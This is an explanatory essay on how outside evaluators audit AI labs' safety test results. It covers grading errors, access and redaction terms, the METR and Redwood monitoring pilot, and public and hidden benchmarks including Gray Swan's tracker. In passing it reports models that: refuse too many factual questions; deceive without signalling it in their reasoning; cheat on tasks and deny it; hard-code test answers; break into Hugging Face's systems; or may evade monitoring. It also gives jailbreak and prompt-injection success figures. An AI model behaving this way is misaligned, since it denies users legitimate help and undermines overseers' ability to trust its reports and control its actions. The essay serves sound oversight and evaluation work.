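Scoring a model only on the worst tenth of its replies magnifies grading errors. Suppose a model fails on 24 of 1,200 prompts, and the grader also wrongly flags 3% of the acceptable replies, or about 35. If flagged replies score 0 and all others score 1, the 59 flagged replies all fall among the 120 with the worst scores. The model then averages 0.51 on those 120, although a perfect grader would give it 0.80.

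Some differences came from the models rather than the grader. Claude was more vulnerable than o3 to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past. It resisted some attacks in less common languages, but apparently because it failed to interpret them, so a model with better language skills could lack that protection.

Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, which raises the opposite worry, that the grader may have favored its own model. Favoritism can't explain why o3 did so well, since it would have helped Claude instead. It could have widened the gap between Claude and the two GPT models, but the transcripts in which those models give detailed help with serious crimes don't depend on a judge's score.

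### What the labs could use

The exercise was more useful for finding failures than for measuring how often they occur. OpenAI learned that GPT-4.1 had agreed in one simulated conversation to put a retired widow's savings into risky, high-fee investments so that her adviser could earn more. Anthropic learned that its models refused so many factual questions that they became less useful, and OpenAI recommended that Anthropic look into this. OpenAI also found Opus 4's written reasoning harder to interpret than o3's, which matters to anyone who hopes to catch misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote in its reasoning that it would, while Opus 4 often deceived without using words for deception.

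It is less clear how much of this was new. OpenAI said Anthropic's misuse findings generally matched its existing priorities, though it valued tests in areas it had explored less, such as whistleblowing. Both companies reported improvements in their next models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but neither credited the exchange for them. GPT-5 came out about a month after the testing ended, which left little time to act on the results.

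The labs also differed on the effort involved. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and thought standard software would make them easier. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic said close coordination took substantial work, and they expected such coordination to remain a small part of their testing.

### The proposed second exchange

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had considered a more formal arrangement. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, says that the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Under the agreement, each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

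Accounts of what happened next conflict. On September 22, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described negotiations as still under way. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), citing a summary on The AI Daily Brief, said the deal had reached the contract stage and then been "abandoned for unknown reasons". Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that the companies had not completed a deal by then. No results from a second exchange seem to have been published.

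A lab can test a rival's public model without an agreement, and Anthropic tested GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's public service. An agreement can add relaxed filters and a chance to discuss the results, as it did in 2025. The ban on keeping data might also stop a lab from training on its rival's test prompts or using the answers to copy its rival's model. But if the ban required testers to delete the answers quickly, nobody could reread them later to look for grading errors like the ones OpenAI found. These effects would depend on how the agreement defined "data".

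The proposed tests would also have come too late to affect the decision to release a model. In mid-September, Elon Musk suggested that the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones let competitors test their models before release. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he said his rivals hadn't accepted. Ehsan quotes him as saying a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had raised an alarm. That liability would make a warning hard to ignore, but it might also make a company's lawyers reluctant to allow the tests. Ehsan suspects that concerns about liability and exposing trade secrets make voluntary deals unstable, but he has no direct evidence of why Musk's proposal stalled.

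In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These evaluators can get source code, training data and unreleased models when their work requires it, which is far more access than Anthropic had when it tested OpenAI's models in 2025. But none of them is a competing developer with a private test set of its own models' failures.

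## What private data does to outside audits

ITPro quotes OpenAI as promising evaluators "training and evaluation data" in its November agreements, in addition to its models and source code. An auditor needs evaluation data to check a safety score. Someone who can only send requests to a model may find dangerous replies that the developer missed, but can't tell whether the developer's published score of 97% is right.

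### What an evaluator can check

Suppose Lab A, whose model failed 30 of 1,000 blunt requests, asks an auditor to check its 97% pass rate. If Lab A provides only the model, the auditor can write 200 new requests and show that the model fails 20 of them. Those failures could be worth finding. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a US government team found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 by testing the product. But those 20 failures wouldn't show that Lab A's figure is wrong, because the auditor's requests may be harder than Lab A's.

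If Lab A also hands over its raw results, the auditor can count the 30 failures and see how many tries each request got, but still has to trust the verdicts. To check them, the auditor needs the model's responses, the guidelines that Lab A's labellers followed, and the judge. The auditor could then reread a random 100 of the 970 responses that passed. If they found no mistakes, the other 870 could still plausibly include about 27 failures, so the true failure rate could be nearly 6%. Rereading all 970 would remove that uncertainty, except in cases where people disagree.

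The auditor needs every prompt and Lab A's threat model to judge whether the test covers the risk. Category names aren't enough, because a set with 100 prompts labelled "fraud" might contain 90 about fake reviews and none about cheating pensioners out of their savings. Rescoring the responses wouldn't reveal this. The auditor can do this check without access to the model, but needs to know enough about fraud to notice what is missing.

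Auditors will have the most trouble checking that Lab A left nothing out. Suppose it ran 1,200 requests and discarded 200 of them as badly written, and the model had failed 60 of those 200. The failure rate on the full set was 7.5%, but an auditor who receives only the final 1,000 records will count 30 failures and confirm the 3%. Lab A may have had good reasons for discarding those requests, or it may have looked for excuses to drop failures. To find out which, the auditor needs the discarded requests and a log of every test run, preferably one that Lab A's staff can't edit.

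| Claim | What the evaluator needs | What they still can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails a new test | The model | That the lab's own score is right anyway |
| The lab added up its score correctly | The verdict on each item and the scoring rule | Wrong verdicts |
| The verdicts follow the lab's rule | Prompts, responses, labelling guidelines and the judge | A bad rule |
| The test set covers the risk | All the prompts and the threat model | Harms that nobody has thought of |
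| The lab left out no failed tests | Discarded items and logs of every run | Runs that the lab never logged |

Better access to the model doesn't make up for missing records. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. METR recommended more checks on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures in biology. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. METR also asked OpenAI to state what computing power, expertise and data it assumed a poorly funded attacker would have. Outsiders can examine the weights of gpt-oss, but the weights don't contain OpenAI's assumptions about attackers.

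An audit doesn't make two labs' scores comparable. An auditor could confirm that both labs' 3% attack success rates are correct, and a customer still wouldn't know which model was safer, because Lab B's attackers had 50 tries and Lab A's had one. But an auditor with both labs' records could explain the difference, and might be able to recalculate one figure using the other lab's number of tries.

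### Which reasons for secrecy apply to an auditor

Labs have four main reasons to keep red-team data private: hazardous content, the risk of spoiling a test, trade secrets and people's privacy. These are decent reasons not to publish the data, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

Some records contain working instructions for weapons or show how to get past a lab's filters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, acknowledge that an evaluator could leak such information or misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They argue that labs can probably manage these risks as other industries do, with on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire, and logs of which files each person opens. The lab can also divide the work by subject, so that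 a biologist reads only the biology records. A few records may be so dangerous that only people with a government security clearance should read them, but that restriction is unnecessary for records such as requests for a phishing email.

Publication can also ruin a test, because other developers may then train on the prompts, perhaps by accident. Sharing the prompts with an auditor who doesn't train models carries little of this risk, provided they don't leak. This reason for secrecy also becomes much weaker once a lab drops a test because its models have become too good at it, as OpenAI did with two prompt-injection tests.

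Trade secrets are the best reason to limit what an auditor sees, because a few organisations evaluate several competing labs. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they fear it could reveal trade secrets. The companies also worry that evaluators working in their offices could take information to rivals. A person who spoke to Reuters said that measures under discussion include having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

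Both measures restrict the evaluators without hiding any particular record from them. That seems better than withholding test data, particularly because an auditor checking a failure rate does not need to know how the lab trained its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

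Testers may not want their names attached to hundreds of attempts to get a bomb recipe, but a lab can replace the names with numbers, as Ganguli and colleagues did. An auditor can then see that 50 people wrote most of the attacks, but not who they are. Conversations from real users are harder to share, because the text itself can identify the person who wrote it. A lab could remove personal details from a sample, or let the auditor run a program they have both agreed on over all the conversations and see only the totals. Even AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter demanding very broad access, makes an exception for customers' sensitive data.

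None of these reasons justifies hiding a result because it is embarrassing, but a lab often has a large say in what counts as a trade secret. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information labs consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

### The METR and Redwood pilot

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that if future models appeared to misbehave less, it might only be because they had become better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. METR argued that testing a model before release can't rule this out, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

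OpenAI tried out such access from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. Reuters reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They used OpenAI-supplied devices that never left its premises, and they had an escort on site.

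METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose the redactions. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, relaying a CNBC report, adds that the two organisations never intended the pilot to make the system fully transparent to the public. They said they expected later evaluations to be more open.

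This arrangement worked well for finding problems. OpenAI received the details and said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. But outsiders had little reason to be convinced, since METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes and readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed something important. The pilot also covered a monitoring system, so it didn't check the scores in OpenAI's system cards.

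METR worked under different terms for other evaluations that year. It published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR was able to state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. A statement about redactions reveals no trade secrets and helps readers judge how far to trust the rest, so it is hard to see a good reason to leave it out.

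In a separate project at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood investigated how the company's agents came to break into Hugging Face's systems. They planned to spend two days there. According to Reuters, the work took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had flagged gaps in the data. If they had made only one visit, they would have had to base their conclusions on incomplete records.

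Even complete records are of limited use if there are too many to read. The researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's redactions and comments had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This suggests that an evaluator may soften a report even if the lab doesn't ask it to.

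### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. One person said that by October 8 Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

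Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions, which is hard to reconcile with the terms of the summer pilot.

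Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new, its exception for new evaluators could let it block a report it dislikes. NPR notes that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

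A lab's right to redact an audit report threatens the auditor's independence less than a right to approve it. If Lab A can only redact confidential details, an auditor who recalculates its failure rate as 7.5% can still write that the published 3% is much too low. If the report needs Lab A's approval, the lab can hold up that sentence too. Redaction can still remove too much, depending on what the contract treats as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Under such a contract, if the raw results counted as confidential, the auditor might have to leave out the 7.5% and the evidence for it.

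By mid-October, more than 200 researchers had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which proposes that labs be allowed to redact information only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's own principles include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes much more sense for a finding that criminals could exploit than for an arithmetic mistake.

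### The terms in December 2026

By December, OpenAI had settled terms with several evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, describes four projects. Transluce's is the closest to an audit of private test data, because its staff will review tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on tasks.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December. Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It also gets selected private tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It can run some of its own tests as well. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides any requests for more access. Transluce accepts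 no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms.

| | METR and Redwood pilot | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Monitoring of OpenAI's agents | OpenAI's alignment tests | Whether models secretly work against their developer |
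| Records | Code and documentation | Selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Training data, evaluation results and monitoring records |
| Publication | Broad summary | A report, without results on internal-only models | Two reports |
| Redactions | Evaluators can't independently disclose them | Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions | Apollo can explain how they affected its conclusions |

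The new terms on redactions are a clear improvement. Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

Transluce should be able to judge whether the tests it sees are well made and whether OpenAI scored them properly. It will have more difficulty showing that OpenAI's tests cover the important risks, because OpenAI can decline to show it other tests. Transluce has promised to tell readers which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how that affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

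Employees could help reveal omitted tests, since someone at Lab A probably remembers throwing out 200 requests. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumors, but it may also keep an employee's account of a discarded test from the public if OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo can't find the records.

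Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this kind of work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

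Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation before the company fired him. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak may have a grievance, but the published terms support his view that the access falls short of the promise.

None of the four projects seems to cover the private prompts behind OpenAI's jailbreak scores. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and Goodfire will study how models work internally. An outside evaluator may therefore describe OpenAI's alignment tests well in 2027 while Astra's 91.5% score on cyber jailbreaks remains unchecked.

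### Two proposals for fuller audits

Labs have mostly negotiated access one contract at a time. Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary that separates access to the model, information about it, and time. They call model access *black-box* if the evaluator can only send requests and read the output, *grey-box* if they can see some of the model's internal workings, and *white-box* if they can see everything and retrain the model. They combine the three aspects into three levels:

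- **AL1:** black-box access and minimal information, perhaps for a minor update to an existing model
- **AL2:** grey-box access and substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable
- **AL3:** white-box access and comprehensive information, for a much larger jump in ability or a release that depends on the evaluation

This scale suits an evaluator looking for hidden dangers, because more access to the model can reveal abilities that ordinary requests miss. It works less well for auditing a published score, because each higher level adds both model access and information. Lab A's auditor needs complete test records but could manage with black-box access, and none of the three levels includes that combination.

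Time is often the scarcest of the three. *AEF-1*, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says at least 20 business days are often necessary. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days for GPT-6 Astra but got four. It had eight days for GPT-5.5, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. With so little time, an evaluator will probably run the tests it already has instead of reading thousands of the lab's transcripts.

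Brundage and colleagues want something closer to a financial audit. They define *frontier AI auditing* as rigorous third-party checks on a developer's safety and security claims, and on its systems and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the lab's. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The company's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or redacted version.

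Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

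Lab A's auditor would need something like AAL-4 to be confident that no secret test runs existed. For now, an auditor can look for gaps in the records and ask employees about them, which should catch careless omissions more often than deliberate ones.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. They propose new ways of paying for audits so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine. Several contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. These contributors would benefit if the proposal succeeded, but they also know better than most what labs refuse to show. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, agrees that the lack of technical standards can lead assessors to design studies inconsistently.

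### Protection for researchers without a contract

Many researchers test a lab's public products without any agreement with the lab. To measure how often a model helps with fraud, they have to ask it for help with fraud, which may break the lab's usage policy. The lab could close their accounts or threaten to sue. Brundage and colleagues recommend *safe harbors*, legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing that apply only if the researchers follow established good practice. Without that condition, the protections would also cover someone who carried out an ordinary attack and called it research.

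A safe harbor would let more people show that a model fails a new test. It wouldn't give them the lab's records, so they still couldn't check a published score.

Evaluators with a contract instead risk losing their access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, a public benefit corporation, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter therefore calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research* list, but a lab that can choose its evaluators may be able to find another one.

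### What the law lets an auditor see

The European Union's AI Act gives more power to regulators than to private auditors. Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission could probably use these powers to obtain private test data. These articles give no such right to an auditor hired by a lab. The Act recommends that large developers use third-party evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR.

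Charnock and colleagues explain that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice are supposed to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, but doesn't specify what each involves. Charnock and colleagues think these standards correspond to their three access levels. If they are right, a company could meet the "best practice" standard with AL1, which includes only minimal information. An evaluator at that level could test the model but probably couldn't check the company's own scores.

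California's SB 53, which requires safety frameworks, also requires large developers to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators when assessing catastrophic risks. This requirement doesn't entitle those evaluators to see the lab's test data. Fathom, a nonprofit, has pushed for legislation under which independent organisations would check AI companies' work.

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Reuters notes that the one-page document doesn't specify how those reviews should work, so an auditor can't use it to demand prompts, labels or logs. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. In Transluce's case, OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more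 access.

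## Common tests and ways to share private ones

A customer may be able to compare two models without either lab's records if someone else tests both in the same way. Researchers, governments and companies have tried this and three other remedies, each of which standardizes only part of the comparison.

| Remedy | What it makes equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Public test set | Prompts, and usually the judge | Training on the prompts, number of tries, safeguards |
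| Hidden test run by an outsider | Prompts, judge and number of tries | Safeguards, and practice against the tester's attacks |
| Standard reporting | The details that readers get | The tests themselves |
| Private test that nobody else sees | Prompts and judge, for labs that take part | Safeguards, unless the lab includes them |

### Public test sets

Researchers comparing attacks once had much the same problem as readers of system cards, because each paper used its own prompts and judge. HarmBench, released in February 2024, gave them a shared set of 510 harmful behaviors to try to elicit, a fixed reply length, and a judge. The paper compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses. But people can still run a public test set in different ways, for example with safeguards on or off.

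Anyone can also train on a public test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that it is increasingly hard to keep test material out of models that learn from much of the internet. If the test consists of harmful requests, a lab may also train on it deliberately, as it would on its own red-team data.

Testers can look for this kind of contamination by writing new prompts from the same instructions as the public ones. If a model fails 1% of the public prompts and 6% of the new ones, it may have learned the public ones, or the new ones may be harder. Running both sets on a model older than the public set helps separate the two explanations, because that model can't have trained on either set.

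Public attack techniques cause a similar problem. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports results from the leaderboard that Timm and colleagues describe. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

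FAR.AI also expressed the results as dollar costs, which are easier to interpret than success rates. Finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while for the other two models the search cost more than $14,200 without finding one. These figures assume a fairly skilled attacker. On Grok, 1,000 attacks using random combinations of techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 attacks using combinations guided by experts produced 385.

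The test clearly separates Grok and Gemini from the other two, but it can't rank Fable 5 against Sol, since both got the best possible score. That score might be too generous, because the judge missed almost a quarter of real failures when Timm and colleagues checked it. An attacker with an unpublished technique may still succeed against either model. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum and says meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

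A model may also recognize a public test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, which researches the dangers of advanced AI, says that agents often cheat on automated tests, for example by hard-coding the answers. It cites an Anthropic note that Claude Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being evaluated on BrowseComp, a public test of web research. If a model behaves better because it recognizes a safety test, its score will make it look safer than it is.

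Public sets still have an advantage over hidden ones because anyone can read and criticize their prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues found harmless requests this way in a set of prompts that were supposed to break company policies.

### Hidden prompts and a common judge

The first full version of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test with 12 hazard categories, dates from December 2024 and has more than 24,000 prompts. MLCommons keeps about half of them hidden to limit contamination. It sends each hidden prompt to the system under test, and a group of judge models decides whether the response violates a written standard. MLCommons then compares the system's share of violations with that of a reference based on small, openly available models.

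The comparison determines the grade. The last column assumes that the reference violates the standard 2% of the time.

| Grade | Share of violating responses | With a 2% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 3% to 6% |
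| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% |

Two models with rates of 1.1% and 2.9% would both get "Good", though one fails more than twice as often. A model with a rate of 0.9% would get "Very good", but chance could easily produce the gap between 0.9% and 1.1%, even with 12,000 prompts. A grade can also change when MLCommons updates the reference, so readers who compare grades from different years need to know which reference each grade used.

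AILuminate gives every model the same prompts, a single try and the same success criterion, which may not match any lab's own policy. For example, a response that is an honest campaign leaflet passes regardless of what OpenAI's usage policy says about campaigning. Scale Labs, which runs its own leaderboard of responses to adversarial prompts, wrote independent definitions of harm because it expected companies' definitions to differ. A shared criterion makes comparison possible, but a company loses points if it deliberately allows something the criterion forbids.

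### Governments as testers

Government institutes can test several companies' models without competing with any of them. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When its testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8%. The judge grading the responses would have to be extremely inaccurate to produce a gap that large by itself.

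Safeguards could explain more of the result. A tester can download an open-weight model and run it without any company's filters, while a closed model accessed through an API may have filters. CAISI also belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in American companies doing well. Neither point makes the result wrong, but a buyer who plans to add filters to DeepSeek's model would need another test.

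The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. This finding reveals a failure that the models share, but a buyer would need each model's cheating rate to choose between them.

Both institutes also work with the companies they test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. Its authors include staff of both institutes and of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most of the lead authors work for Gray Swan, the red-teaming company whose attacks appear in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards.

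### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched a much broader common test, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on December 1, 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company writes the benchmarks, keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data, and says it publishes every result. The chemical and biological tests each cover 54 of those models, and the test of *reward hacking*, or cheating to complete a task, covers 20.

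The benchmarks also count different things, as three sets of results show.

| Test | What the rate counts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| Hidden instructions | Chance of a success within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |
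| November public competition | Successes per message from an attacker | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% |

The figures for hidden instructions come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Gray Swan's chart gives the rate of at least one success within 1, 10 and 15 different attacks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron as the share of 15 attempts that succeeded, which would be a much worse result. If the attacks were independent, a success rate of about 17% per attack would be enough to give a 94.3% chance of at least one success in 15.

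For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan's headline figure is the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. On chemical weapons, it is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%, respectively. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so a patient attacker would succeed more often than the headline figures suggest.

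The reward-hacking test has no attacker. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The large gaps in this test are probably real, but the order of the leading models is doubtful. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Astra's rate was 0.8%, which would result if it cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In that case, treating the two results as independent, the 95% interval for Claude's rate minus Astra's would run from about −0.4 to +7 percentage points.

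No single ranking covers all the tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places for reward hacking, while Google's newest models resisted hidden instructions best. A bank whose agent reads strangers' emails should care more about resistance to hidden instructions, while a software company that lets an agent work unsupervised on its code might care more about reward hacking.

The competition figures need the most caution. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so its rates, like Cisco's multi-turn ones, don't show how many conversations ended in a success. The overall 2.8% success rate also covers 4,508 people with very different skills, only 1,179 of whom ever succeeded. Gray Swan keeps the models anonymous during competitions, so attackers can't concentrate on a company they dislike.

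### Gray Swan's customers and funding

Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls what it publishes about them. Faisal adds that the company has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But Gray Swan earns money from the developers it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as customers. It also reports that Gray Swan raised $40 million at a valuation of $200 million, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

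Developers may also help pay for the attacks. Gray Swan gets attacks for its tests from its public competitions, and its *Latest News* says that it and "leading AI labs" offered the prize money for a $300,000 challenge in October 2026. Gray Swan says it funds the evaluations, but running attacks on models is a separate expense from collecting them, so the tracker still depends partly on the companies it ranks.

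The results don't look like favoritism. Google is a Gray Swan customer, and its models came first on one test and last on another. xAI is also a customer, and its Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model had the worst result on hidden instructions.

A more serious possibility is that Gray Swan's customers have had more practice against its attacks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a sales page, offers labs private red teaming by top competitors, with transcripts and raw data on every attempt. A lab that buys this service and trains on the results will probably do better against similar attacks in the tracker, even if it never sees the tracker's own prompts. Its model may well have become safer, but some of its lead over a lab that bought nothing would come from familiarity with how Gray Swan's attackers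 work, and that part might disappear against other attackers.

Gray Swan also sells training that makes models more resistant. On December 2 it added results to the tracker for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Gray Swan has used the Cygnet name for its own hardened models, so it is apparently grading its own product with its own test. The company has a commercial interest in the original Nemotron doing badly and the Cygnet version doing well. An outside body could check both results if Gray Swan gave it the prompts and transcripts.

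The tracker is still better evidence for comparing models than two system cards, because one organisation runs the same items on every model in a benchmark. Its weaknesses are also easier to fix than those of a private lab test. Gray Swan could disclose which developers have bought red teaming or training, and for which models.

### Standard reporting

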